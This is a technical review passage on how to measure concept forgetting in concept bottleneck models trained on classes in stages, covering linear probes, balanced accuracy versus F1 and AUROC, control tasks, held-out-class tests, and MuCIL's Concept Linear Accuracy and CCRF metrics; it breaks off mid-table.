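# Measuring whether concept-based models keep their concepts as they learn new tasks

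## Concept bottleneck models and training in stages

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that classifies an input using attributes a person can name, called concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, the model first scores concepts such as "webbed feet" or "yellow crown", and then predicts the species from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any modern image network into such a model, reviving an idea that researchers had tried on faces and animals in 2009. CBMs are appealing because a person can see which scores a prediction rests on and correct any that are wrong.

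In most work on CBMs, researchers train the model once, on a fixed set of classes. A deployed model may have to learn new classes later, and neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they acquire new ones. In an ordinary classifier, this loss shows up as wrong answers. In a CBM, the concept scores can also stop matching their labels. The model may still identify the species correctly when the score labeled "webbed feet" no longer tracks webbed feet, which makes its explanation false. Researchers have proposed several ways of measuring what happens to the concepts, and they do not all test the same thing.

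### From image to concepts to class

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where x is the image, g maps it to one score per concept, and f maps the concept scores to a class. In practice, g consists of a large image network that turns the pixels into features (numbers with no assigned meaning) and a further layer that turns the features into concept scores. Each output of that layer is a concept neuron. For birds, f is a single linear layer. For every species, it multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results, and the model predicts the species with the highest total.

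A toy model with three concepts and two classes shows the arithmetic. Given a photograph of a gull, the model scores each concept from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

| | webbed feet | yellow bill | red crown | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concept score for the photograph | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| weight for "gull" | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| weight for "woodpecker" | −2 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |

The model predicts "gull", mostly because of the feet. If a user sets "webbed feet" to 0 and "red crown" to 1, the totals become −0.2 and 3.0 and the prediction changes to "woodpecker". Koh and colleagues call such an edit an intervention. It can change the prediction because the class layer receives only the concept scores.

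The full bird model has 112 concepts and 200 species. It gets about 3% of the concept labels wrong. Its most accurate version gets the species wrong 19.9% of the time, versus 17.5% for a comparable network without concepts.

That most accurate version comes from joint training, which adjusts f and g together to reduce the class error plus λ times the concept error. For birds, Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01. Sequential training instead trains g first and then fits f to its predicted scores, while independent training fits f to the true concept labels without using g. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a problem with joint training. They trained models that graded knee arthritis from X-rays through a single concept. For each of the ten concepts they tried, the joint model graded more accurately than a predictor given the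 concept's true value. The score must therefore have carried class information beyond what the label contains, which is known as leakage.

### Where the concept labels come from

Training g requires labels for which concepts are present in each input. For CUB, the standard bird benchmark of 11,788 photographs, crowdworkers supplied these labels. Each photograph has 312 yes/no attributes, and each answer came from a single worker who was not a birding expert. Many of the attributes come from splitting one question, such as wing color, into options like "red wings" and "brown wings". The answers are noisy, because one worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They then kept only the concepts that at least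 ten species shared, which left 112.

The vote replaces per-image labels with per-class labels, so all gulls have the same concept labels. In the X-ray data, by contrast, radiologists graded ten signs, such as bone spurs, on each knee, and two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different signs. Per-class labels are cheaper and more consistent, but they are wrong for some images. A gull standing in water is labeled as having webbed feet even when the picture doesn't show them, and a female or young bird may lack the colors of the adult male. These errors affect any measurement that treats the labels as correct.

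Most image collections have no attribute labels, but a language model can supply concepts for them. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) prompts GPT-3 for features of each class, then discards candidates that are too long, too close to a class name or nearly identical to a concept already on the list. An image-text model converts the images and remaining concepts into comparable vectors and scores each image against each concept by taking the dot product of their vectors. The concept neurons learn to reproduce these scores. *Language Guided Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Continual Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with ChatGPT and the image-text model CLIP. Its prompts, given in the supplement, ask for sentences on the appearance, color, size, shape or surroundings of a class. Neither method requires a person to look at the images. The labels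 are the image-text model's estimates, so a concept neuron can match them perfectly and still be wrong about what an image shows.

In *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models*, Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of source, with human annotations for CUB and GPT-3.5 for two collections of everyday images, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. They give every image of a class the same concepts and accept that the labels are noisy.

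### Learning classes in stages

In class-incremental learning, a model learns classes over a sequence of tasks, which some papers call experiences or phases. Each class appears in only one task. The model trains only on the current task's images, but at test time it must choose among all the classes so far without being told which task an image belongs to. Suppose the toy model learns gulls and woodpeckers first, then cormorants and goldfinches. It must then tell all four apart, including gulls from cormorants, which it never trained on together.

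Without precautions, training on cormorants and goldfinches moves the network's weights toward values that suit those birds and away from the values that suited gulls. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts how McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found that even a little training on new data wiped out most of the old learning. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Some researchers in the 1980s had hoped that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks when it trains on them mixed together, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

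Two numbers usually summarize the damage. Let $acc_i^t$ be the accuracy on held-out images of task $i$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $t$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Agrawal and colleagues define final average accuracy (FAA) and average forgetting (AF) as

$$FAA = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} acc_i^T \qquad\qquad AF = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(acc_i^i - acc_i^T\right)$$

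FAA is the mean accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. AF is the mean drop in accuracy on a task from just after the model learns it to the end of training. It excludes the last task, which the model has had no time to forget. Both measures are necessary because models with the same FAA can differ in how much they forgot. Van de Ven and colleagues describe one model that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one, and another that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one. Both have an FAA of 0.5. If both had mastered the old task at first, AF is 1 for the first model, which forgot that task, and 0 for the second, which never learned the new one.

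AF has more than one definition. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the final accuracy on a task from the model's best accuracy on it before the latest round of training, which may not be the accuracy just after learning the task. In the paper's example, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 over four tasks. Forgetting is 0.3 by the paper's definition and 0.2 by the formula above, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

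CBMs lose a lot of accuracy when they are trained in stages. Agrawal and colleagues trained a joint CBM on CUB in a single stage and reached an accuracy of 0.72. When they split the species across five tasks, FAA was 0.38 and AF was 0.36. With ten tasks, FAA was 0.22 and AF was 0.50.

Those staged results already include the most common remedy, replay. The model keeps a small buffer of earlier examples and trains on them again during each later task, usually by adding the error on the buffer to the error on the new images. Even a small buffer can help a lot, because retaining something takes less training than learning it. Here the buffer held 500 images, or two and a half per species once all 200 have been introduced. A CBM's buffer can store each image with its class label alone or with its concept labels too, but the concept neurons get direct practice on old concepts only if the concept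 labels are stored. Agrawal and colleagues store both. Where privacy or storage limits rule out keeping images, other methods store less. Javadi and colleagues keep only the average features of each old class, and create substitutes for its images by shifting the features of a similar new class to that average.

### Which concepts exist, and when

New classes may need new concepts, and researchers have made three different assumptions about when those become available. According to Agrawal and colleagues, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2022), an early study of CBMs under continual training, gave the model the whole list of concepts from the start. The toy model would then have a neuron for "yellow belly" during its first task, although the concept isn't needed for gulls or woodpeckers. This makes measurement easy, because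 the concept layer has the same neurons after every task. Agrawal and colleagues object that in real use nobody has the list in advance.

*ICICLE* (Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each task its own set of concepts. These concepts are prototypical parts, which are unnamed reference patches that the model learns from training images, ten per class. Each task adds a new layer of prototypes, and each prototype counts only toward its own class, so a patch showing a gull's foot never supports "cormorant". All the layers use the same image network, so when that network changes in a later task, an old prototype can begin to match different parts of a picture. Rymarczyk and colleagues call this interpretability concept drift.

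Agrawal and colleagues let classes share concepts, and each task can use all the concepts from earlier tasks plus any new ones. A model that has learned "cat" through whiskers, pointy ears, four legs and sociability can reuse the last two for "golden retriever", but has to add golden fur and floppy ears. In the bird example, the model reuses "webbed feet" for cormorants and adds "yellow belly" for goldfinches. Javadi and colleagues also work with a growing set of concepts, as do Lai and colleagues (2024), whose method CONCIL needs concept labels for every image.

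A growing concept set is the most realistic of these arrangements and the hardest to measure, because some change is legitimate. Training on cormorants further adjusts the "webbed feet" neuron, and classes learned earlier gain weights on concepts added later. Javadi and colleagues plot the largest weights for the Tree Swallow over four phases. The concepts that count in favor of the species stay, while later phases add concepts that count against it. A measurement that treated every difference from the earlier model as damage would penalize these additions.

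### What "still there" can mean

The basic tool for looking inside a network is the linear probe. A researcher takes a trained network, keeps its weights fixed, records its activations on many images, and trains a separate linear classifier to predict one concept label from them. If the probe does well on new images, the activations contain the concept in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. In CUB, about 90% of a typical concept's labels are "absent", so a probe that always answered "absent" would get only roughly 10% wrong. Koh and colleagues ran probes on a bird network trained without concepts and got 9% of the labels wrong, which is only slightly better than that baseline, while the CBM's own concept neurons got 3% wrong. They also point out that even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not whether the network's prediction depends on it.

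Suppose that after the second task the toy model scores "webbed feet" at 0.3 on the old gull photograph, down from 0.9, with everything else in the table unchanged. "Gull" now totals 1.3 and "woodpecker" −0.3. Unless a new class scores above 1.3, the answer is still "gull" and the class accuracy shows no loss, but a user who reads the scores would conclude that the bird has no webbed feet. A probe on the features might still find the feet without trouble. Whether the concept is "still there" depends on which of five questions one is asking:

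- Can the concept be read, in that a linear probe recovers "webbed feet" from the activations better than a stated baseline?
- Can the class be predicted from the concepts, so that the scores taken together still separate one species from another?
- Is the concept active, with a score above some chosen threshold, on one image or on a set share of images?
- Is the concept in use, so that changing its score changes the predicted species?
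- Does the concept mean the same, or does the "webbed feet" neuron now respond to something else, such as water in the background?

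## Can a linear probe still read the concept?

Suppose the toy model learned gulls and woodpeckers in its first task and has just finished training on cormorants and goldfinches. A researcher can test whether "webbed feet" is still readable in three ways. She can score the model's own concept head, which is its layer of concept neurons after the latest training. She can apply a frozen probe, which she trained on the activations after the first task and hasn't changed since. Or she can train a refitted probe from scratch on the new activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use the same distinction between frozen and refitted probes for language models.

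Let $h_t(x)$ be the activations for image $x$ after task $t$, taken just below the concept neurons, and let $c_j(x)$ be 1 if concept $j$ is labeled present and 0 if not. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, and a score $S$ compares that sum with the labels on held-out images:

$$\text{head}_j(t)=S(v_t\cdot h_t,\,c_j)\qquad \text{frozen}_j(s,t)=S(w_s\cdot h_t,\,c_j)\qquad \text{refitted}_j(t)=S(w_t\cdot h_t,\,c_j)$$

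Here $v_t$ is the weight vector of the model's own concept neuron after task $t$, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the weight vectors of probes fitted after an earlier task $s$ and after task $t$, respectively. Concept $j$ is decodable after task $t$ if the refitted probe's score beats a stated baseline.

The concept neuron and the frozen probe are both linear, so a refitted probe could have arrived at either one's weights. Given enough labeled images, it should do at least as well as both. That makes the three scores useful in combination:

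| What the new training did | own head | frozen probe | refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| changed the concept neurons but not the features | falls | holds | holds |
| moved the features, and the concept neurons followed | holds | falls | holds |
| moved the features, and the concept neurons did not follow | falls | falls | holds |
| removed the concept from the features in linear form | falls | falls | falls |

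A user of the model sees only the head's output. Refitting requires labeled images of the old classes, which the researcher may have kept but which aren't available when the model learns new tasks without replay. A high refitted score therefore means that someone with the old data could rebuild the concept neuron, but the explanation the user sees may still be wrong.

### Forgetting in the features

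Researchers first used refitted probes to study the forgetting of classes. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, pointed out that a network can fail an old task without having lost any information about it. If training merely shuffled the order of the features, the old classification layer would apply its weights to the wrong features and accuracy would collapse, although every feature would still be there. They defined representation forgetting between an earlier network $\theta_a$ and a later one $\theta_b$ as

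$$T\big(W_a f_{\theta_a}(X_a),\,Y_a\big)-T\big(W_b f_{\theta_b}(X_a),\,Y_a\big)$$

where $X_a$ and $Y_a$ are the images and class labels of the old task, $f_\theta$ produces the features, and $T$ is accuracy on test images. $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the best linear classifiers for the old task on the earlier and later features, so the second term is a refitted probe.

In one experiment, an image network learned half the classes of CIFAR-10 and then the other half, with nothing to prevent forgetting. Its accuracy on the first half fell from 85% to 63.6%. The accuracy of a refitted probe on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, so most of the network's drop in accuracy came from a mismatch between the features and the old classification layer.

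The gap was wider over ten tasks on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the first task dropped from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a refitted probe still reached 64.8% at the end. Replay with 20 stored images per class raised the network's final accuracy by about 40 points, to 61.3%, and the probe's accuracy by 11 points, to 76%.

These probes can overstate what a network has learned. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a probe on the network's first block, which computes little more than edges and patches of color, got 63.5%. Much of what a probe reads from the last block may therefore be easy to read from almost any image features, so a probe on an early layer or an untrained network is a better baseline than guessing.

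Another experiment trained the network on each CIFAR-100 task as a stream. The network scored only 18.6% on the first task right after learning it, but a probe refitted after all ten tasks scored 39.8% on that same task. The original classification layer may have had too little training, or later tasks may have improved the features. Either way, a refitted probe can use information that the model itself never could, so its score is a poor measure of what the model had learned earlier.

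Davari and colleagues tested only class labels and told the network which task each test image came from. Their formula measures concept forgetting if $Y_a$ is replaced with the labels of one concept, but their percentages do not apply to concepts. The formula also does not show how a surviving concept has moved or whether a simple realignment would recover it. These are among the distinctions *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tries to make.

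### Do frozen probes survive further training?

The recent evidence on frozen probes comes mostly from language models, where researchers would like to train a probe once and keep using it as the model changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of pairs, each linking a name to a one-word task, then some distracting words, then a question about one of the names. Their probe predicted the answer, one of 25 words, from the activations at the end of the question. During a seven-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning on coding problems, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. A probe refitted at each checkpoint also started at 86.4% but fell only to 79.2%.

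Refitting therefore recovered about half of the frozen probe's loss. The rest is less certain, because another refitted probe on the same training run showed no clear trend. The comparison also can't neatly divide the frozen probe's loss into "moved" and "erased". Ravulapalli and Chadha cite similar work by Duan (2026), who found that frozen probes go stale after updates like fine-tuning but not after updates like quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

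Tsatsos (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was further trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other was the developer's chat model. He measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where chance is 50%. The probes scored between 87.8% and 93.1% on the base models, and their scores changed by −1.1 to +2.7 points on the successors.

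The probes still worked even though the direction separating the two kinds of request had turned by 17° to 35°. A probe's output changes only when features move along its weights, so features can shift a long way in other directions without affecting it. Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and found that the extra training on reasoning had turned them by similar amounts. The size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUROC.

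The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because their probes had different tasks. A probe that picks one word out of 25 can go wrong at many narrow boundaries, while a probe that ranks requests from harmless to harmful has only one. The models also changed by different amounts. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the ones he checked had barely changed from their base models, but Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe lost 15 points during that kind of training. The type of training is evidently not enough to predict whether a probe will still work. Neither study involved images or a sequence of tasks with new classes, so for a concept bottleneck model, the frozen probe has to be tested directly on the later model.

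### Scoring the model's own concept head

Marconato and colleagues were early to measure this kind of loss in CBMs. They asked whether training on concept labels reduces forgetting in the representation, and introduced two metrics for how much information a model loses about its learned concepts as new tasks arrive. They also found that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output, stayed more stable when the model had trained with attribute labels. A stable map is only indirect evidence that a concept is readable, because the "webbed feet" neuron could keep depending on the same pixels while its score for a gull falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

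Scoring the head directly is simpler. The formula for average forgetting works for concepts if you replace class accuracy with the share of concept labels the head gets right.

When the concept set grows, though, the evaluator must choose which concepts to score. The final score on the gull images can cover only the concepts from the first task, or it can also include those added since. Including the later concepts mixes forgetting with a different failure, in which the model never learned to apply a new concept to old classes. This failure matters in practice because new concepts often apply to old classes. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, used an image-text model to find the pictures in three image collections that matched concepts introduced in later tasks. On average, 35.7% of the matches belonged to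 earlier classes.

*Learning New Concepts, Remembering the Old* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) presents CONCIL, a method that treats each update of the concept layer and the class layer as a linear regression. Ji and colleagues list CONCIL among the methods whose updates exactly match a fit to the full history of training data. As long as the features stay fixed, a concept head updated this way is already a refitted probe, so forgetting can't make it perform worse than one.

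An exact fit can still give poor accuracy. When Ji and colleagues ran CONCIL on CUB, its class accuracy, averaged over the phases, was 55.2% with four phases and 48.5% with twenty. These figures cover only classes, so a concept head needs to be scored separately.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy is a bad score because most concepts are absent from most images. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test images show webbed feet. A probe detects them in 12 of those 20 images and wrongly detects them in 50 of the other 980. The table compares this probe with a useless one that always outputs "absent".

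| | working probe | always "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| balanced accuracy | 77.4% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives found (12 of 20, or 60%) and the share of negatives correctly rejected (930 of 980, or 94.9%). F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of alarms that are correct, which here is only 12 of 62, or 19%. It equals twice the number of correct alarms, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed positives, which here is 24/(24 + 50 + 8).

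Accuracy is especially misleading when used to measure forgetting. If the working probe is the concept head after the first task and the useless probe is the same head after the second, the model has lost the concept completely, but its accuracy has risen by 3.8 points. Average forgetting would be negative, which normally means improvement.

F1 reveals this collapse, but it also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose half of the 1,000 images showed webbed feet and the probe kept the same two rates. It would find 300 of the 500 and raise about 26 false alarms. Its F1 would rise from 0.29 to 0.73, while balanced accuracy would stay at 77.4%. Test sets change in this way when new classes are added, so a task with many ducks would make "webbed feet" look better remembered even if the concept neuron hadn't changed. Researchers who prefer F1 can avoid this problem by using the same test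 images at every stage.

Both scores also depend on the threshold that separates "present" from "absent". AUROC doesn't, because it depends only on how the examples are ranked, but this means it can miss a change that a user would notice. If training lowered every "webbed feet" score by 0.6, AUROC would stay the same, but webbed feet would be marked "absent" for nearly every gull.

Tsatsos saw this kind of shift on a second set of prompts. At a fixed threshold, his probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the successors trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. AUROC on that set changed by at most about four points. It therefore makes sense to report a concept head's AUROC together with a score at the threshold that users see.

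### When class identity is enough

No choice of score helps if the labels themselves allow a shortcut, as per-class labels do. Let $M_{kj}$ be 1 if class $k$ has concept $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y(x)$ be the class of image $x$. Then the concept label is a sum of class indicators:

$$c_j(x)=\sum_k M_{kj}\,\mathbf{1}[y(x)=k]$$

For the four birds in the toy example, "webbed feet" is 1 for a gull or a cormorant and 0 otherwise, so it equals the gull indicator plus the cormorant indicator.

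Now suppose that a network's features contain class identity and nothing else, in a form that a weighted sum can read. For every class $k$ there are weights $u_k$ for which $u_k\cdot h(x)$ is 1 on images of that class and 0 on all others. A probe can add these weights together:

$$w_j=\sum_k M_{kj}\,u_k \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w_j\cdot h(x)=\sum_k M_{kj}\,\mathbf{1}[y(x)=k]=c_j(x)$$

The probe classifies every image correctly, although the network does not represent feet. It would do equally well with a concept like "has an even number of letters in its name", which holds for both gulls and woodpeckers. The problem is easy to see when there are few classes. In the first task, every gull has webbed feet, a yellow bill and no red crown, while every woodpecker has a red crown but neither webbed feet nor a yellow bill. All three concepts therefore amount to a single label, and we cannot determine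 which of them a probe trained on that task alone has found.

The derivation requires the class indicators to be linearly readable, whereas a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. This may be why a probe on the bird network that Koh and colleagues trained without concepts barely beat the "absent" baseline, even though the network classified most species correctly. A study has to rule out the possible shortcut, whose strength will differ between networks.

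It is hard to rule out from concept accuracy that a model guesses the species and infers the concepts from it. A rough calculation could use a program that guesses the species and looks up that species' concepts in a table. Say it guesses wrong 20% of the time, and each concept belongs to 10% of species. If the wrong guesses were random, a wrong species would still have the right label for a given concept 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the program would get only 3.6% of concept labels wrong (0.2 × 0.18). Real mistakes tend to be between similar species and would cause even fewer concept errors. The joint CBM that Koh and colleagues trained gets about 20% of species and 3% of concept labels wrong, which is about what the program would produce.

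When a model is trained in stages, the shortcut ties concept scores to class scores, so the concept scores may be a second measurement of class forgetting. If the features stop separating gulls from goldfinches, the probe can no longer infer "webbed feet" from the species, and the concept appears forgotten. Replay that keeps the species separable makes every concept appear preserved.

### Testing within a species

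The shortcut fails within a single class. All gull images have the same class indicator, so if the features held only class identity, the probe would give them all the same "webbed feet" score and AUROC would be exactly 50%.

Ji and colleagues ran this test on CUB. Their method, RetroCBM, keeps summary statistics of earlier images so that predictors for concepts named in later phases can still be trained on them. The training targets normally come from an image-text model, but for this test they used human attribute labels. They fitted predictors for newly named color attributes with and without the statistics from earlier classes, and measured how well each predictor ranked images of the same species.

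Adding the earlier-class statistics raised within-species AUROC from 48.98%, about chance, to 53.22%. Mean average precision, which is higher when images that have an attribute rank above those that don't, rose from 18.47% to 21.28% against the same human labels. Even with the statistics, the predictors were barely better than chance at identifying which of two birds of the same species had the color in question.

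Results were better when measured by agreement with the image-text model. For each new concept, Ji and colleagues took the 10% of old images that the image-text model ranked highest and counted how many the predictor also ranked in its own top 10%. Random ranking would find 10% of them. On CUB with ten phases, RetroCBM found 48.5% and the earlier method CI-CBM found 23.0%. A predictor can score well on this measure by picking out the right species, and any mistakes it shares with the image-text model count as successes.

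Noise in the human labels lowers within-species scores, but it probably doesn't explain a result so close to chance. Even if a third of the "present" answers and a tenth of the "absent" answers were wrong, independently of the predictor's score, a perfect color detector would still get an AUROC of about 78%. The experiment tests concepts that were introduced late, so it doesn't measure forgetting. It does show that a concept score can help find the right kinds of birds even when it is nearly useless for describing an individual bird.

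A within-species test needs image-level labels that vary within a species. CUB's majority vote gives every image of a species the same labels, which makes the test impossible. The raw labels do vary, but CUB has only about 59 photographs per species. With 30 test images, 6 of which show the attribute, random guessing gives an AUROC between roughly 37% and 63% about two-thirds of the time. Because of this noise, only an average over many species and attributes is very informative.

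Other differences between individuals can also make the result misleading. If males have both a yellow crown and a black throat and females have neither, a detector for black throats would pass the test for yellow crowns.

Even with per-image labels, a probe tested across all species can score well by recognizing the species instead of the concept. If 95% of gull photographs and 2% of woodpecker photographs show webbed feet, and the test has equal numbers of each, guessing from the species alone is right 96.5% of the time. A fair comparison would measure how much better the probe does than a second classifier given only the species. With per-class labels, the second classifier is always right, so no probe can beat it.

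### Control tasks

Probes of language models have a similar problem. A probe for parts of speech can score well by memorizing that "walk" is usually a verb, without detecting the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on made-up labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes creating these labels by giving each distinct word a random tag and relabeling the whole text with those tags. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the made-up ones. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones with similar part-of-speech accuracy.

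The equivalent for birds is to randomly label an invented concept as present or absent for each species, with "present" as common as it is for the real concept. If the features encode class identity linearly, the derivation above also applies to the invented concept, so both probes score 100% and selectivity is zero. This would be true even if the network also had an excellent detector for webbed feet, because the real concept's probe cannot score above 100%. Low selectivity therefore leaves open whether the network has such a detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, interprets low selectivity in much the same way.

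Researchers who study language models, the field where control tasks originated, have criticized them. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the made-up task is nothing like language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, preferred to measure how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how hard they are to extract.

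*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the method's assumption that a model's activations can't encode random labels, so that any success on them must come from the probe. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones. By selectivity, the gap between those two scores, it was the worst of the probes, although another comparison had pointed the other way. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption. For a network trained to recognize species, the assumption is plainly wrong, because the activations are supposed to encode species, and a probe can use that information to recover a random label assigned to each one. The control is still worth running on birds, but as a measure of how much of the probe's score could be explained by class identity.

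A second kind of control is more closely tied to the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state from one point in its reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognizing only the position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks the link between each state and its own label. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 28.4 AUROC points for one model and 26.3 for the other.

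To use species instead of positions, a researcher would shuffle the "webbed feet" labels among the gull photographs, do the same within every other species, and train the control probe on the shuffled labels. That probe could still learn which species usually have webbed feet, so any advantage the real probe had over it would have to come from differences between individual photographs. When all gulls have the same label, shuffling changes nothing and the advantage is zero.

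### Testing on held-out classes

If only per-class labels exist, the best remaining option is to test the probe on classes it never saw. A researcher can train the "webbed feet" probe on gulls, woodpeckers and goldfinches, then test it on cormorants. A lookup table built from the training birds can't help because it has no entry for cormorants. After the model learns later tasks, she can repeat the test with the same split to see whether the concept still carries over to the held-out species.

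Tsatsos tested his probes this way, using only types of request that were missing from their training data. Each type was paired with a contrast in similar words, such as asking how to kill a Python process and asking how to kill a person. The probes scored 15 to 20 AUROC points higher than a classifier given only the text of the requests. On prompts from other sources, which lacked this careful pairing, the margin was 3 to 20 points, depending on the model, so the choice of held-out examples made a large difference to the probes' apparent advantage.

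Cormorants would make the bird test easy. Like gulls, they usually appear in photographs with water, so a probe that had learned to detect water instead of webbed feet would pass. Kingfishers would make the test harder because they also appear near water but have no webbing between their toes.

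## Can the class still be predicted from the concepts?

Agrawal and colleagues measure how well a linear classifier can predict the class from the outputs of the concept neurons, whereas the probes described so far predict a concept label. They call the result Concept Linear Accuracy, or LA. The name is easy to misread, because LA does not compare concept scores with their labels. If the "webbed feet" neuron responded to water and the "red crown" neuron to tree bark, LA for gulls and woodpeckers could still be close to 100%.

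The full notation is $LA(t,\mathcal{Y},\mathcal{C})$, where $t$ is the number of tasks the model has trained on, $\mathcal{Y}$ is a set of classes and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of concepts. The researcher freezes the model after task $t$, runs images of the classes in $\mathcal{Y}$ through it, and records the logits of the neurons for the concepts in $\mathcal{C}$. Logits are the model's raw scores before it converts them to values between 0 and 1. The researcher then trains a new linear classifier to predict the class from these logits, and its accuracy is LA. For example, if the classes are gulls and woodpeckers and the concepts are the original three, LA after the third task measures how well those three neurons still separate the two species.

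In a concept bottleneck model, computing LA amounts to replacing the class layer with a newly fitted one. As with a refitted probe, the result can be better than what the model itself achieves.

### How MuCIL predicts a class

Agrawal and colleagues introduced LA together with a model of their own, MuCIL (Multimodal Concept-Based Incremental Learner). MuCIL differs from an ordinary CBM in a way that affects how to read its LA. It processes an image in four steps:

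1. An image network turns the picture into a series of vectors, one per patch. A language network turns the text of every concept known so far, such as "webbed feet", into a vector called its anchor. All the vectors have 768 numbers.
2. Two transformer layers process the patches and anchors together, so that each concept's vector can take in information from the image. The model keeps one output vector $\mathbf{c}'_j$ for each concept $j$ and discards the outputs for the patches.
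3. The language network also turns each class name into a vector $\mathbf{y}_k$. The score for class $k$ is the sum of that vector's dot products with all the concept vectors, and the highest score wins.
4. Separately, one small layer, shared by all the concepts, converts each concept vector into a single score for whether the concept is present. These scores are the concept neurons.

A new concept adds one more vector to the input and a new class adds one more name, so the model can learn both without adding parameters. Training minimizes the class error, the error of the concept neurons, and a "grounding" error that is low when a single linear map can recover every anchor from its output vector. Because most concepts are absent from an image, training gives more weight to mistakes on those that are present.

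The class score can be rearranged:

$$s_k=\sum_j \mathbf{c}'_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_k=\Big(\sum_j \mathbf{c}'_j\Big)\cdot\mathbf{y}_k$$

MuCIL's classifier adds up the concept vectors and compares the total with each class name. It does not use the concept neurons, whose values are a different quantity computed from the same vectors. Unlike in the toy CBM, editing a concept neuron therefore cannot change the predicted class. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrate interventions on a separate linear layer trained on the neurons, and they list a method that works without that layer as future work.

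LA therefore measures a classifier that MuCIL does not use. It can still be useful for assessing the neurons, which a user would look at to see which concepts the model has found.

MuCIL classifies well. On CUB with five tasks and a buffer of 500 images, its final average accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.38 for a joint CBM under the same replay scheme.

### Concept-Class Relationship Forgetting

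Concept-Class Relationship Forgetting (CCRF) measures how far LA falls as training goes on. Let $\mathcal{Y}_k$ be the classes that first appear in task $k$, and $\mathcal{C}_k$ all the concepts known by then. The drop for task $k$ by a later stage $t$ is LA just after the model learned the task, minus LA for the same classes and concepts after task $t$:

$$d_{k,t}=LA(k,\mathcal{Y}_k,\mathcal{C}_k)-LA(t,\mathcal{Y}_k,\mathcal{C}_k)$$

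At each stage, $D_t$ is the mean drop over all the earlier tasks, and CCRF is the mean of $D_t$ over the stages from the second task to the last, $T$:

$$D_t=\frac{d_{1,t}+\dots+d_{t-1,t}}{t-1}\qquad\qquad CCRF=\frac{D_2+\dots+D_T}{T-1}$$

Suppose a model trains on three tasks with these results:

| | LA after task 1 | LA after task 2 | LA after task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| classes from task 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
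| classes from task 2 | | 0.85 | 0.83 |

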